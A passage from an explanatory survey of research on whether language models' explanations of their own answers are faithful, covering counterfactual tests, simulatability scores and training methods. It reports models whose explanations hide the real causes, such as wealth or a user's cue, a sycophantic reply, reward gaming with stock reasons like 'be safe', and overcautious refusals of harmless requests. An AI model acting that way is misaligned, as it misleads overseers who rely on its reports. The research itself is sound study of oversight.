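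$$f(g(x)) = f(x), \qquad f(x_{C=c}) = \hat{y}(c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x_{U=u}) = f(x)$$

for all the rewordings and values that the auditor tries. Only the middle equation tests the claimed cause. The other two are searches for omissions, and wording is just one of the many things that an explanation might omit.

Removing or adding one cause may have no effect if another is enough on its own, as with two medical findings that each suffice for a diagnosis. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has a ratio above 0.40 or lives in a listed postcode. If the applicant's only problem is the ratio, moving her to a listed postcode changes nothing, because the model was already refusing her. The auditor can detect the postcode rule only by varying the postcode of someone with a low ratio. So it helps to vary the unmentioned factors at more than one value of the claimed cause. Because language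 models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, the auditor needs to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

Published tests often cover only part of this. Chuang, Wang and colleagues test the claimed cause in *FaithLM* by counting an explanation as faithful if contradicting its content shifts the model's prediction. Sun uses a test for omissions that inserts random adjectives before the nouns in a text. The new explanation should mention the inserted word if the prediction changes, but an unchanged prediction provides no evidence about faithfulness. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) combines sensitivity and invariance tests for models that infer emotions from facial movements.

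### Editing one fact at a time

The debt ratio shows why clean edits are difficult, since an auditor can't change it without also changing the repayments or the income. If the applicant earns 4,000 a month and repays 1,880, the auditor can lower her ratio to 0.35 by cutting the repayments to 1,400 or by raising the income to about 5,370. A model that really refuses everyone who repays more than 1,500 would accept her after the cut in repayments but not after the rise in income. An auditor who tried only the cut would wrongly conclude that the model uses the ratio.

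Other edits describe people who could not exist. Giving a 23-year-old job applicant 20 years of experience changes one fact, but the model may respond to the impossible combination rather than to the experience. Changing the age as well makes the CV believable, but then the auditor can't tell which change mattered.

Researchers usually have another AI model make the edits, and that model makes mistakes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an automated test that removes an object from a picture and checks whether the model's explanations mention the change. In a manual audit of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 87.9%. Reviewers judged that the question still made sense after the edit in 86.1% of cases. Errors this frequent matter when the effect under study is only a few percentage points.

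One remedy for deletions is to change the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in blanked-out words. Blanks are less unnatural to this model because it saw them throughout training, but this doesn't help with linked facts. If an applicant's age is blanked out but the graduation date is not, the model can still estimate the age.

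### Comparing effects with explanations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, built a method around edits of this kind. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 about two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In both versions, the explanations mostly cited traits, skills and age, and never cited gender.

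The method extends this comparison to every concept in a question.

1. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, with alternative values for each. It also sorts them into categories such as behaviour and identity.
2. The auxiliary model rewrites the question, replacing or removing one concept at a time.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains every answer.
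4. A statistical model estimates how much each edit changed the answers.
5. The auxiliary model reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential.
6. The researchers compare the two lists.

The effect of a concept $C$ on the answer to question $x$ is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{c' \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C=c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big),$$

where $V$ is the set of alternative values and $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, so the statistical model pools information across questions. It assumes that concepts in the same category tend to have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction.

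The *explanation-implied effect* of a concept is the share of explanations, over the original and edited questions, that present the concept as a cause. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this share and the concept's measured effect, across the concepts in a question. The score is 1 if explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to mention the concepts with the smallest effects.

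One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man wanted help measuring things, and the rich man was double-checking the oven temperature. The model had to say who was generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
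| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |
| Faithfulness score | −0.34 | | 0.72 | |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, both often chose the man who was asking for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity alone can't explain the original answer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models reluctant to judge people whose social status is stated, and that the explanations hide this.

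GPT-3.5 got a fairly high score of 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had about three-quarters as much effect as the men's behaviour. A correlation over three concepts can be high even when the explanations leave out a major cause. The score also doesn't measure the direction of an effect. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, but an explanation that cited wealth and got the direction backwards would have scored the same as one that got it right.

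Over 30 such questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals are wide and overlap (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The scores also don't measure how harmful the omissions are. GPT-4o's explanations more often omitted the influence of safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often omitted social bias, which may be worse. All three models scored 0.95 on the five questions with a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car, which suggests that the method doesn't find unfaithfulness everywhere.

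Scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, between 0.30 and 0.50. One question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, refuses hospital meals, and denies being underweight. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. For the medical questions, the researchers removed facts instead of replacing them, because it is hard to say what a slightly different test result should imply.

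The auxiliary model introduced some errors. When it had to change the race of two people in one question, it also changed their genders, so the researchers relabelled the concept as "social identities". The method also sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Matton and colleagues think editing several concepts at once could fix this.

### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Researchers can test an explanation by giving it to an observer and seeing whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs. If it does, the explanation has *counterfactual simulatability*. This test suits explanations in ordinary language better than comparing lists of causes, because such explanations often convey more than a list of factors, such as how two factors combine.

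*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the idea to 18 models. Each model answered questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. In both conditions they saw the original question and answer. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

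$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%.

To avoid unnatural edits, the researchers used real cases from the same data that differed from the original in at most two features, rather than writing the changed questions themselves. They note that an earlier editing method, by Matton and colleagues, had produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. However, real cases don't isolate the claimed cause, because two features may change together and the explanation may cite neither.

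Explanations improved prediction for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes diagnoses but only 6% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. On those dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

Part of the gain has little to do with a model's knowledge of itself. Without explanations, the predictors too often guessed that a changed question would get a different answer. One predictor made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18% with explanations. Any text that made the original answer look well founded might have prevented some of these mistakes.

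The researchers checked by substituting explanations from models in a different family, such as Gemini instead of Claude, that had given the same answer. For the Claude models, the gain was 28.0% with the substitutes and 30.2% with Claude's own explanations. Across the five families, a model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which was statistically significant in every family. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain something that models from other families could not supply, although the substitutes provided most of the gain.

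Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same on reading-comprehension questions. Llama 3's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points and of predictions about other models by 18 points on average. A predictor can learn what the passage says from the reasoning, which helps it predict any model that has read the same passage. Hong and Roth also tested explanations that named the sentence that feature attribution ranked as most influential. These raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points when written in a fixed template, but by only about 2 points when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution results as fluent prose.

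### Misleading but consistent

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also counted the cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. This happened in about 7% of cases for the more capable models, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the two smallest models listed, it was 13% and 15%. In some of these cases, the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

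The failures did not mainly involve protected characteristics. In income predictions, the failure rate was about the same whether or not the two people differed in race, sex or age. In predictions of whether breast cancer would return, it was 1.83 times as high when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Models may simply be bad at describing how they use such a factor.

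Random variation explains less than half of the shortfall. If a model's answers to the same question vary across runs, even a perfect explanation won't make them fully predictable. The researchers therefore ran two models repeatedly on every changed question and calculated how accurate a predictor would be if it always gave the model's most common answer.

| Model | Gain from explanations | Gain from knowing the most common answer |
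|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Gemma's explanations fell 65 points short of perfect prediction, and its inconsistency accounts for only 9 of those points. Qwen's inconsistency accounts for 22 of its 64-point shortfall. Most of the unfaithfulness occurred even though the models answered consistently.

Consistency here means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. The researchers also varied the wording of the instructions, telling Qwen3-32B that it was an assistant, a professional or a specialist in the field. The gain on three of the tasks was 27%, 30% and 26%. An auditor who looked only at how little these figures varied would not learn how far they were from 100%.

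### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the question. In others, such as the hint experiments, they also planted the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started from unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real users. An AI investigator picks out something odd in the responses, proposes causes and tests them by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. A separate AI judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. One investigation costs a dollar or two.

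In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a random-number function with parameters called "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random whole number from 0 to "max" minus 1, so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, which indicates that the original names misled the model by suggesting a range.

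Rewording is the right test when the claimed cause is specific words. Renaming parameters changes the claimed cause when the explanation cites their names, even though the code still does the same thing. In another case, a story prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the model turned a light comedy into a tale of psychological decline. When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

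Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured result of each edit, not on the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as making a difference if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if it changes the rate by at most 15. Filters remove edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna. These choices give clear cases but miss subtle ones. If a sentence about religion raised every applicant's chance of a loan by 4 points, CHIVE would count it as making no difference.

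The researchers used these results to evaluate three tools that translate a model's internal activations into words or labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with help from a tool. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

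In a summary on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues draw a lesson for the company's own safety evaluations, which sometimes report that a model "viewed" a way around its permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the workaround as illegitimate. The researchers would like experiments to verify such counterfactual claims, but concede that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates a model's belief.

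They also found less sign of self-knowledge than *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did. They trained two small models on the results of these experiments, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on an advantage of a few points.

### How much detail a cause needs

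An explanation can pass a test that changes its claimed cause and still be a poor guide to the model's behavior. Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants only when their debt ratio exceeds 0.40. Its refusal of the applicant could be explained in three ways: her ratio is 0.47, she has debt, or her ratio is above 0.40. Each explanation would stay the same however the application was worded. Each also identifies a real cause, because the model would accept her if she cleared her debts. The table treats each explanation as a rule for refusal and applies it to ten ratios.

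| Debt ratio | Model's decision | "The ratio is 0.47" | "The applicant has debt" | "The ratio is above 0.40" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.39 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| 0.41, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.47 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Correct predictions | | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The explanations differ in proportionality, or how much detail the cause includes. "The ratio is 0.47" is too narrow, just as "scarlet" is too narrow when the pigeon pecks at anything red. An applicant who took it literally might reduce her ratio to 0.45 and apply again. "The applicant has debt" is too broad, and might lead her to pay off debts that the lender doesn't mind.

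The scores depend on which ratios the auditor tries. If all ten had been above 0.40, "the applicant has debt" would have scored 10. If one had been 0.47 and the other nine below 0.40, "the ratio is 0.47" would also have scored 10. Even the perfect score leaves the limit slightly uncertain, because "above 0.39" also predicts all ten decisions.

Real readers interpret explanations less literally. If the applicant is told that her ratio is 0.47, she will probably assume that this is too high. She then supplies part of the rule from her own knowledge of lending. The language models that act as predictors in simulatability tests can do the same, so their accuracy depends on their prior knowledge as well as on the explanation.

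### Explanatory depth

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies Woodward's theory to AI models and argues that an explanation should state a rule. Let $b(X)$ be the model's output for an input $X$. A rule $G$ explains the output for $X_1$ if, within a chosen margin of error $\varepsilon$, it is right about $X_1$ and about at least one other input $X_2$ that gets a different output:

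$$G(X_1) = b(X_1) \pm \varepsilon, \qquad G(X_2) = b(X_2) \pm \varepsilon, \qquad b(X_1) \neq b(X_2).$$

All three explanations of the refusal meet this condition, even "the applicant has debt", which correctly implies that someone with no debt would be accepted. A feature attribution does not meet it, because an applicant who sees a high score for the debt ratio learns that the ratio mattered but not how it affected the decision.

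A single alternative case is not enough for Buijsman either. "You would have been accepted with a ratio of 0.35" is true, but it leaves open whether 0.39 would have been enough. Buijsman makes the same complaint about a program that explains why a clerk with an income of 800 was refused a loan and adds that an income above 900 would have been enough. The clerk still can't tell what would happen with an income between 800 and 900. Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a system that recommended insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision were no better at identifying the decisive factor than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying it, but no better at predicting the system's advice, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision.

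Buijsman then gives standards for ranking rules. Other things being equal, a more *abstract* rule is better. One description is more abstract than another if the second implies the first but not the reverse. A ratio of 0.47 implies a ratio above 0.40, which implies having debt. Abstractness alone would rank "the applicant has debt" highest, although it is the least accurate of the three. *Accuracy* counts against it, as it does against the claim that high cholesterol causes heart disease. A further standard, *specificity*, excludes lists of alternatives. If the lender also refused people for missed payments, "she had a high ratio or missed payments" would cover more refusals, but this applicant would not learn from it which problem was hers.

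Buijsman also values breadth, including rules that hold for more than one model. For example, an image classifier learned to recognise tench, a kind of fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A broad explanation is that models pick up irrelevant features that correlate with the right answer in their training data. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't help check whether one model's account of one decision is faithful. Buijsman accepts that covering more models is not always an improvement.

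A model that uses a limit may also be unable to state it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to change an input just enough to alter their own prediction. In the lending example, a good answer would be to lower the ratio from 0.47 to 0.40. They report that models can't do this reliably.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to give a longer list of standards for explanations of a network's internal workings. They call these standards *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them, consistency, covers both agreement between repeated runs of the same method and freedom from contradiction. They consider three other virtues most important for choosing between explanations: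 simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

*Fruitfulness* is how well an explanation predicts data that were not available when it was devised. The rule "above 0.40" would be fruitful if the auditor had derived it from five applicants and it then held for the other five. *Simplicity* rules out a complete record of the network's calculations, because such a record is perfectly accurate but compresses nothing.

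An explanation is *hard to vary* if small alterations make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth makes a testable prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, and the prediction is false. But one could also replace Demeter with any other god without affecting what the myth predicts, so nothing in the evidence supports her in particular. They define an explanation $E$ as hard to vary if no slightly edited version scores higher on

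$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity.

By this standard, the lender's rule does well on the ten ratios. Moving the limit from 0.40 to 0.45 makes the rule no simpler and gets two decisions wrong. But if the only data were ten paraphrases of the application with the ratio of 0.47, a limit of 0.45 would fit as well as 0.40, and so would "she has debt" or "she lives in the wrong postcode". The formula would favour whichever was simplest, and simplicity is a poor guide to what a model uses. In the network with two nodes that each copy the input, the simplest circuits that gave the right output left out half the mechanism.

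## Training models to explain themselves consistently

Developers can use consistency as a training target as well as a test. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns the reward, so it matters which kind of consistency they reward. Three kinds are easy to confuse:

- the explanation stays the same when someone rewords the question;
- the explanations of related answers agree with one another;
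- the explanation agrees with the model's behaviour, so that a reader can use it to predict what the model will do in other cases.

If a model is rewarded for giving the same explanation however a question is worded, it can earn the full reward by always giving one stock reason, regardless of what it bases its answer on.

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) trains a model to give consistent explanations across related questions. The method starts from a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". A language model then writes related questions and answers them to fit the explanation, for example by saying that penguins can fly. Training on such data made LLaMA 2 13B's explanations 10.0% more consistent on the four datasets used for training and 4.5% more consistent on seven others. Consistent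 explanations can still be false, as in the penguin example.

Only agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour bears directly on faithfulness, and whether training for it helps depends on the cases used. The imaginary model screened applicants by postcode but cited experience. Training it on the original 100 applicants would not correct that explanation, because the explanation fits every decision even though it is false.

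In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat such targets as versions of one objective, which scores several of a model's outputs together instead of one at a time. They recommend combining it with an ordinary training objective, because a model can otherwise satisfy it trivially. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

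### Ignoring a biasing cue

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for training a model to reason the same way with and without a misleading cue. The team collected GPT-3.5's chains of thought for ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a cue to each question, such as a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen answer was right, and trained the model to write its original reasoning anyway.

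Before training, such a suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect on new tasks was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own reasoning without cues. The average effect of eight other biases fell from 43 points to 27, and to 38 in the control model.

These tests measure whether the answers became less biased, not whether the stated reasons produced them. Training on answers alone, without reasoning, achieved most of the same reduction. Training also did not make the model mention the cues more often. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 replies that followed a cue and found that GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases before training and in none afterwards. Its chains of thought became more faithful only because the cues influenced its answers less.

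The training also did not make answers more stable under rewording. Over ten paraphrases of each question, the answers varied slightly more than before training, and the control's answers varied just as much.

### Self-CTRL

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) directly rewards agreement between explanations and behaviour. A model explains how it handles a kind of task and separately does a task of that kind, without seeing either reply while writing the other. A scoring function $\phi$ then measures how well the explanation $e$ fits the behaviour $y$, and training maximises the average of $\phi(e, y)$. *Explanation training* changes only the explanations, *behaviour training* changes only the behaviour, and mixed training changes both.

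The first task used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Pres and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to write out realistic flips for every coin, but taught it to state the probabilities of only 50. For 40 of the others, they used explanation training. If the model produced $h$ heads and $t$ tails and stated a probability $p$, its reward was

$$\phi = \frac{h \ln p + t \ln (1-p)}{h+t}.$$

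With 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 earns −0.61, stating 0.5 earns −0.69 and stating 0.3 earns −0.95.

On the last ten coins, which were kept for testing, the match between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64. A perfect match would score 1, and stating the average for every coin would score 0, so giving the same answer every time can't explain the gain. A model taught the true probabilities of the 40 training coins did no better, at 0.62. These figures are rough because they come from ten coins and one training run.

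The second task was about refusals. The model described in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as those involving discrimination, and separately answered a request of that type. Eight copies of the model, each instructed to take a different moral outlook, judged whether the answer followed the stated rule.

Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up stating the principle "be safe" for everything. Almost any answer fits that principle, so rewarding explanations that agree with behaviour can still favour a stock reason. A model could also earn the reward by promising to refuse every request and then doing so. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for concrete criteria and, when training behaviour, penalised refusals that the stated rule did not require.

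They also tested the trained models in ways that differed from the reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether a model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing that model's rule. Gemini also wrote new requests that a model should refuse under its own rule, and the researchers checked whether the model refused them. Finally, they measured how often attempts to get harmful content succeeded.

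| Training | Share of possible improvement in Gemini's predictions | Requests refused as the rule implied | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations | 81% | 92% | Somewhat below 15.0% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules much better predictors of the model's behavior. Gemini had no part in the training, so the improvement did not come only from learning to please the judges. But some rules became more accurate because they prohibited less. One request asked the model to read university applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. Before explanation training, the model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help anyway. After training, the model still agreed to read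 the statements, but its rule prohibited only things like recipes for explosives, and the judges' score rose from 0 to 1.

A single statement that the model complies with almost anything short of serious crime might have predicted many of the same decisions. Pres and colleagues report no comparison with such a statement, so it is unclear how much the model learned about how it handles particular kinds of request.

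The method worked less well with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything from the start. Vague and specific rules both fitted its behaviour, so the reward could not distinguish between them. The rules did little to improve Gemini's predictions. Pres and colleagues conclude that the training data must include both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. They did not test deliberately adversarial requests, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

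### Making an explanation true

Behaviour training could make a false explanation faithful by changing the model to fit it. This is acceptable under a causal definition of faithfulness. Suppose a screening model rejects applicants because of their postcodes but gives "too little experience" as the reason. If training makes the model decide by experience, that explanation correctly describes what causes its new rejections, even though the explanation came first. It is still false for the earlier rejections.

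The model must also adopt the stated reason, not just produce outputs that agree with it. A model whose stated rule is to refuse requests for personal data might instead learn to refuse anything that sounds risky. It would then follow the rule on many training examples, but the rule would be a poor account of why it refuses.

Something similar seems to have happened in the refusal experiment. After behaviour training, Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, while the reported gains imply that its accuracy with the rule hardly changed, from about 71% to about 72%. Pres and colleagues suggest that training to satisfy vague rules moved the model towards generic good behaviour, which Gemini could predict without reading the rules. A control model, trained on the general opinion of its answers from judges who saw no rule, was even slightly better at refusing the requests its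 rule implied it should refuse.

Behaviour training made the model safer, but there is little evidence that it made the explanations more faithful. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

### Keeping up with changes in behaviour

Training can change how a model behaves, so an explanation that was correct at the start may be out of date by the end. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations stay accurate as its behaviour changes. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue, such as a hint, and trained the model to predict those changes. They also penalised it for changing its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway.

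When the trained model's current behaviour differed from the old record, its explanations matched the current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. If the model had only memorised its training examples, its explanations would have matched the record. Without the penalty, the explanations did match the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to answer nonsense questions, without giving it any explanations of those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new ones. When they swapped activations between prompts, the answer and the explanation tended to shift together (correlation 0.89, versus 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty). This suggests the model uses some of the same internal computation for both, which a high consistency score alone could not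 show. However, they trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue-based task.

### Rewarding explanations with counterfactual tests

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) describes another method, which uses a test for unmentioned causes as a reward. The test is to insert a word or a hint into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, a model might read that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answer that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to wanting credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy, but it should leave it out if the answer stays the same.

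Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when $M = I$ and 0 when they differ. The insertion changes the answer in half the examples, so a model that always or never mentions it has an average reward of 0.5.

For inserted words, the correlation between $M$ and $I$ rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and reached 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If a model mentions the word half the time, a correlation of 0.54 means it is right in about 77% of cases. Reported scores for hints are higher, at up to 0.66 on the original tasks and 0.69 on new datasets. But the paper gives the same figures for a simpler method that trains models to answer yes or no to whether the insertion mattered, so some of them may be errors.

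A model can't achieve these gains by repeating a stock reason, because the explanation has to change with the insertion's effect. But the test counts any appearance of the inserted word as a mention, even if the explanation doesn't present it as a reason. The original model also produced the training labels, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards those labels.

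*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought when another model can use it to predict the answer to a changed question. In one set of tests, the change was to remove a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Before training, a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one reply, the model argued that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would "align with your perspective" and answered that it was fine.

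When a language model wrote the changed questions and they varied more widely, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a predictor that never saw the reasoning improved too, so the gain there came from more consistent answers rather than from better explanations.

### Whether the training carries over

Hase and Potts's training worked on new cues that favoured an answer, but much less well on cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A score for detecting influential cues while avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues favouring an answer and from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on cues did not help with the more varied questions, and training on those questions did not help with cues. Cheah and colleagues found weak transfer from inserted words to hints in Llama, with a correlation of 0.18, but none from hints to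 inserted words and none in Qwen.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) studied whether training a model in one style of explanation carries over to other styles. They used a feature attribution method to find the word in a text that most influenced a model's classification. They then trained models to explain themselves in one of three ways: naming that word, blanking it out, or replacing it to reverse the classification. For "I hate waking up early", a model might name "hate", blank it out, or change it to "love". An explanation passed if making the edit changed the model's answer.

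In sentiment classification of short social media posts, the larger model's pass rate for naming a word rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Masking even the most influential word changed the answer in only about 30% of the training examples, so 25.5% is a better result than it looks. Training on correct classifications instead did not produce a similar gain.

Training in one style also improved explanations in the others. Since the test edits the cited words, consistency alone can't account for the improvement. But all three styles depend on spotting an influential word, and an outsider could often guess that a word like "hate" matters. The gains transferred reliably to new tasks only for naming words, where pass rates rose by 7.2 points on sentence comparison and 4.4 on news topics. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's behaviour, and they did not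 study chains of thought.

None of these studies tested a trained model on influences like the names and religions in the hiring and loan experiments. Those influences are subtle and nobody planted them as hints, so a model's success at disclosing planted hints is limited evidence that it would disclose them.

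## How consistent but wrong explanations mislead overseers

An *overseer* is a person, institution or monitoring model that uses explanations to judge whether an AI system deserves trust. Suppose an auditor examines a model that rejects job applicants because of their postcodes but always gives too little experience as the reason, however the application is worded.

If a model's explanations consistently cite experience when it actually rejects applicants based on their postcode, an auditor may well approve it. Experience is a legitimate reason to reject someone, but a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or income, so the false explanation hides the possible discrimination the audit was meant to find.

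If the company thinks the model rejects too many people, it may lower the experience requirement. That won't change whom the model rejects, because it doesn't use experience in its decisions. The model will also reject an applicant who spends two years gaining experience and then reapplies from the same address.

The explanation fails in a different way when conditions change. It fitted all 100 of the original decisions because experience and postcode were perfectly correlated. Suppose the company starts using the model in another city, where half the applicants live in postcodes that the model rejects and half live in postcodes that it accepts. Half the people in each group have a lot of experience. Out of every 100 applicants, the model will now reject 25 experienced people and accept 25 inexperienced ones, so the explanation will predict only 50 of the 100 decisions correctly.

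Repeated agreement can also end an audit too soon. An auditor with a limited budget who gets the same result from ten rewordings has a reason to move on. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, found that people who trusted the system more agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't prove that trust made people use the evidence less, and the study didn't test whether consistent explanations increase trust.

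An explanation that changes with the wording at least gives the auditor a reason to keep looking. If the model cited inexperience in one version and weak references in another, the auditor might try changing other facts and discover the effect of the postcode. Faithful explanations can change too, so the auditor will sometimes investigate when nothing is wrong, but this only adds some work.

### How many unfaithful explanations pass

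Suppose an auditor has 1,000 explanations, of which 300 are unfaithful. As in the earlier Bayesian example, a rewording test passes 95% of faithful explanations and 85% of unfaithful ones, while a test that changes the claimed cause passes 90% of faithful explanations and 10% of unfaithful ones. The table shows how many explanations would pass on average.

| Test passed | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total | Share unfaithful |
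|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Rewording | 665 | 255 | 920 | 27.7% |
| Changing the claimed cause | 630 | 30 | 660 | 4.5% |
| Both | 598.5 | 25.5 | 624 | 4.1% |

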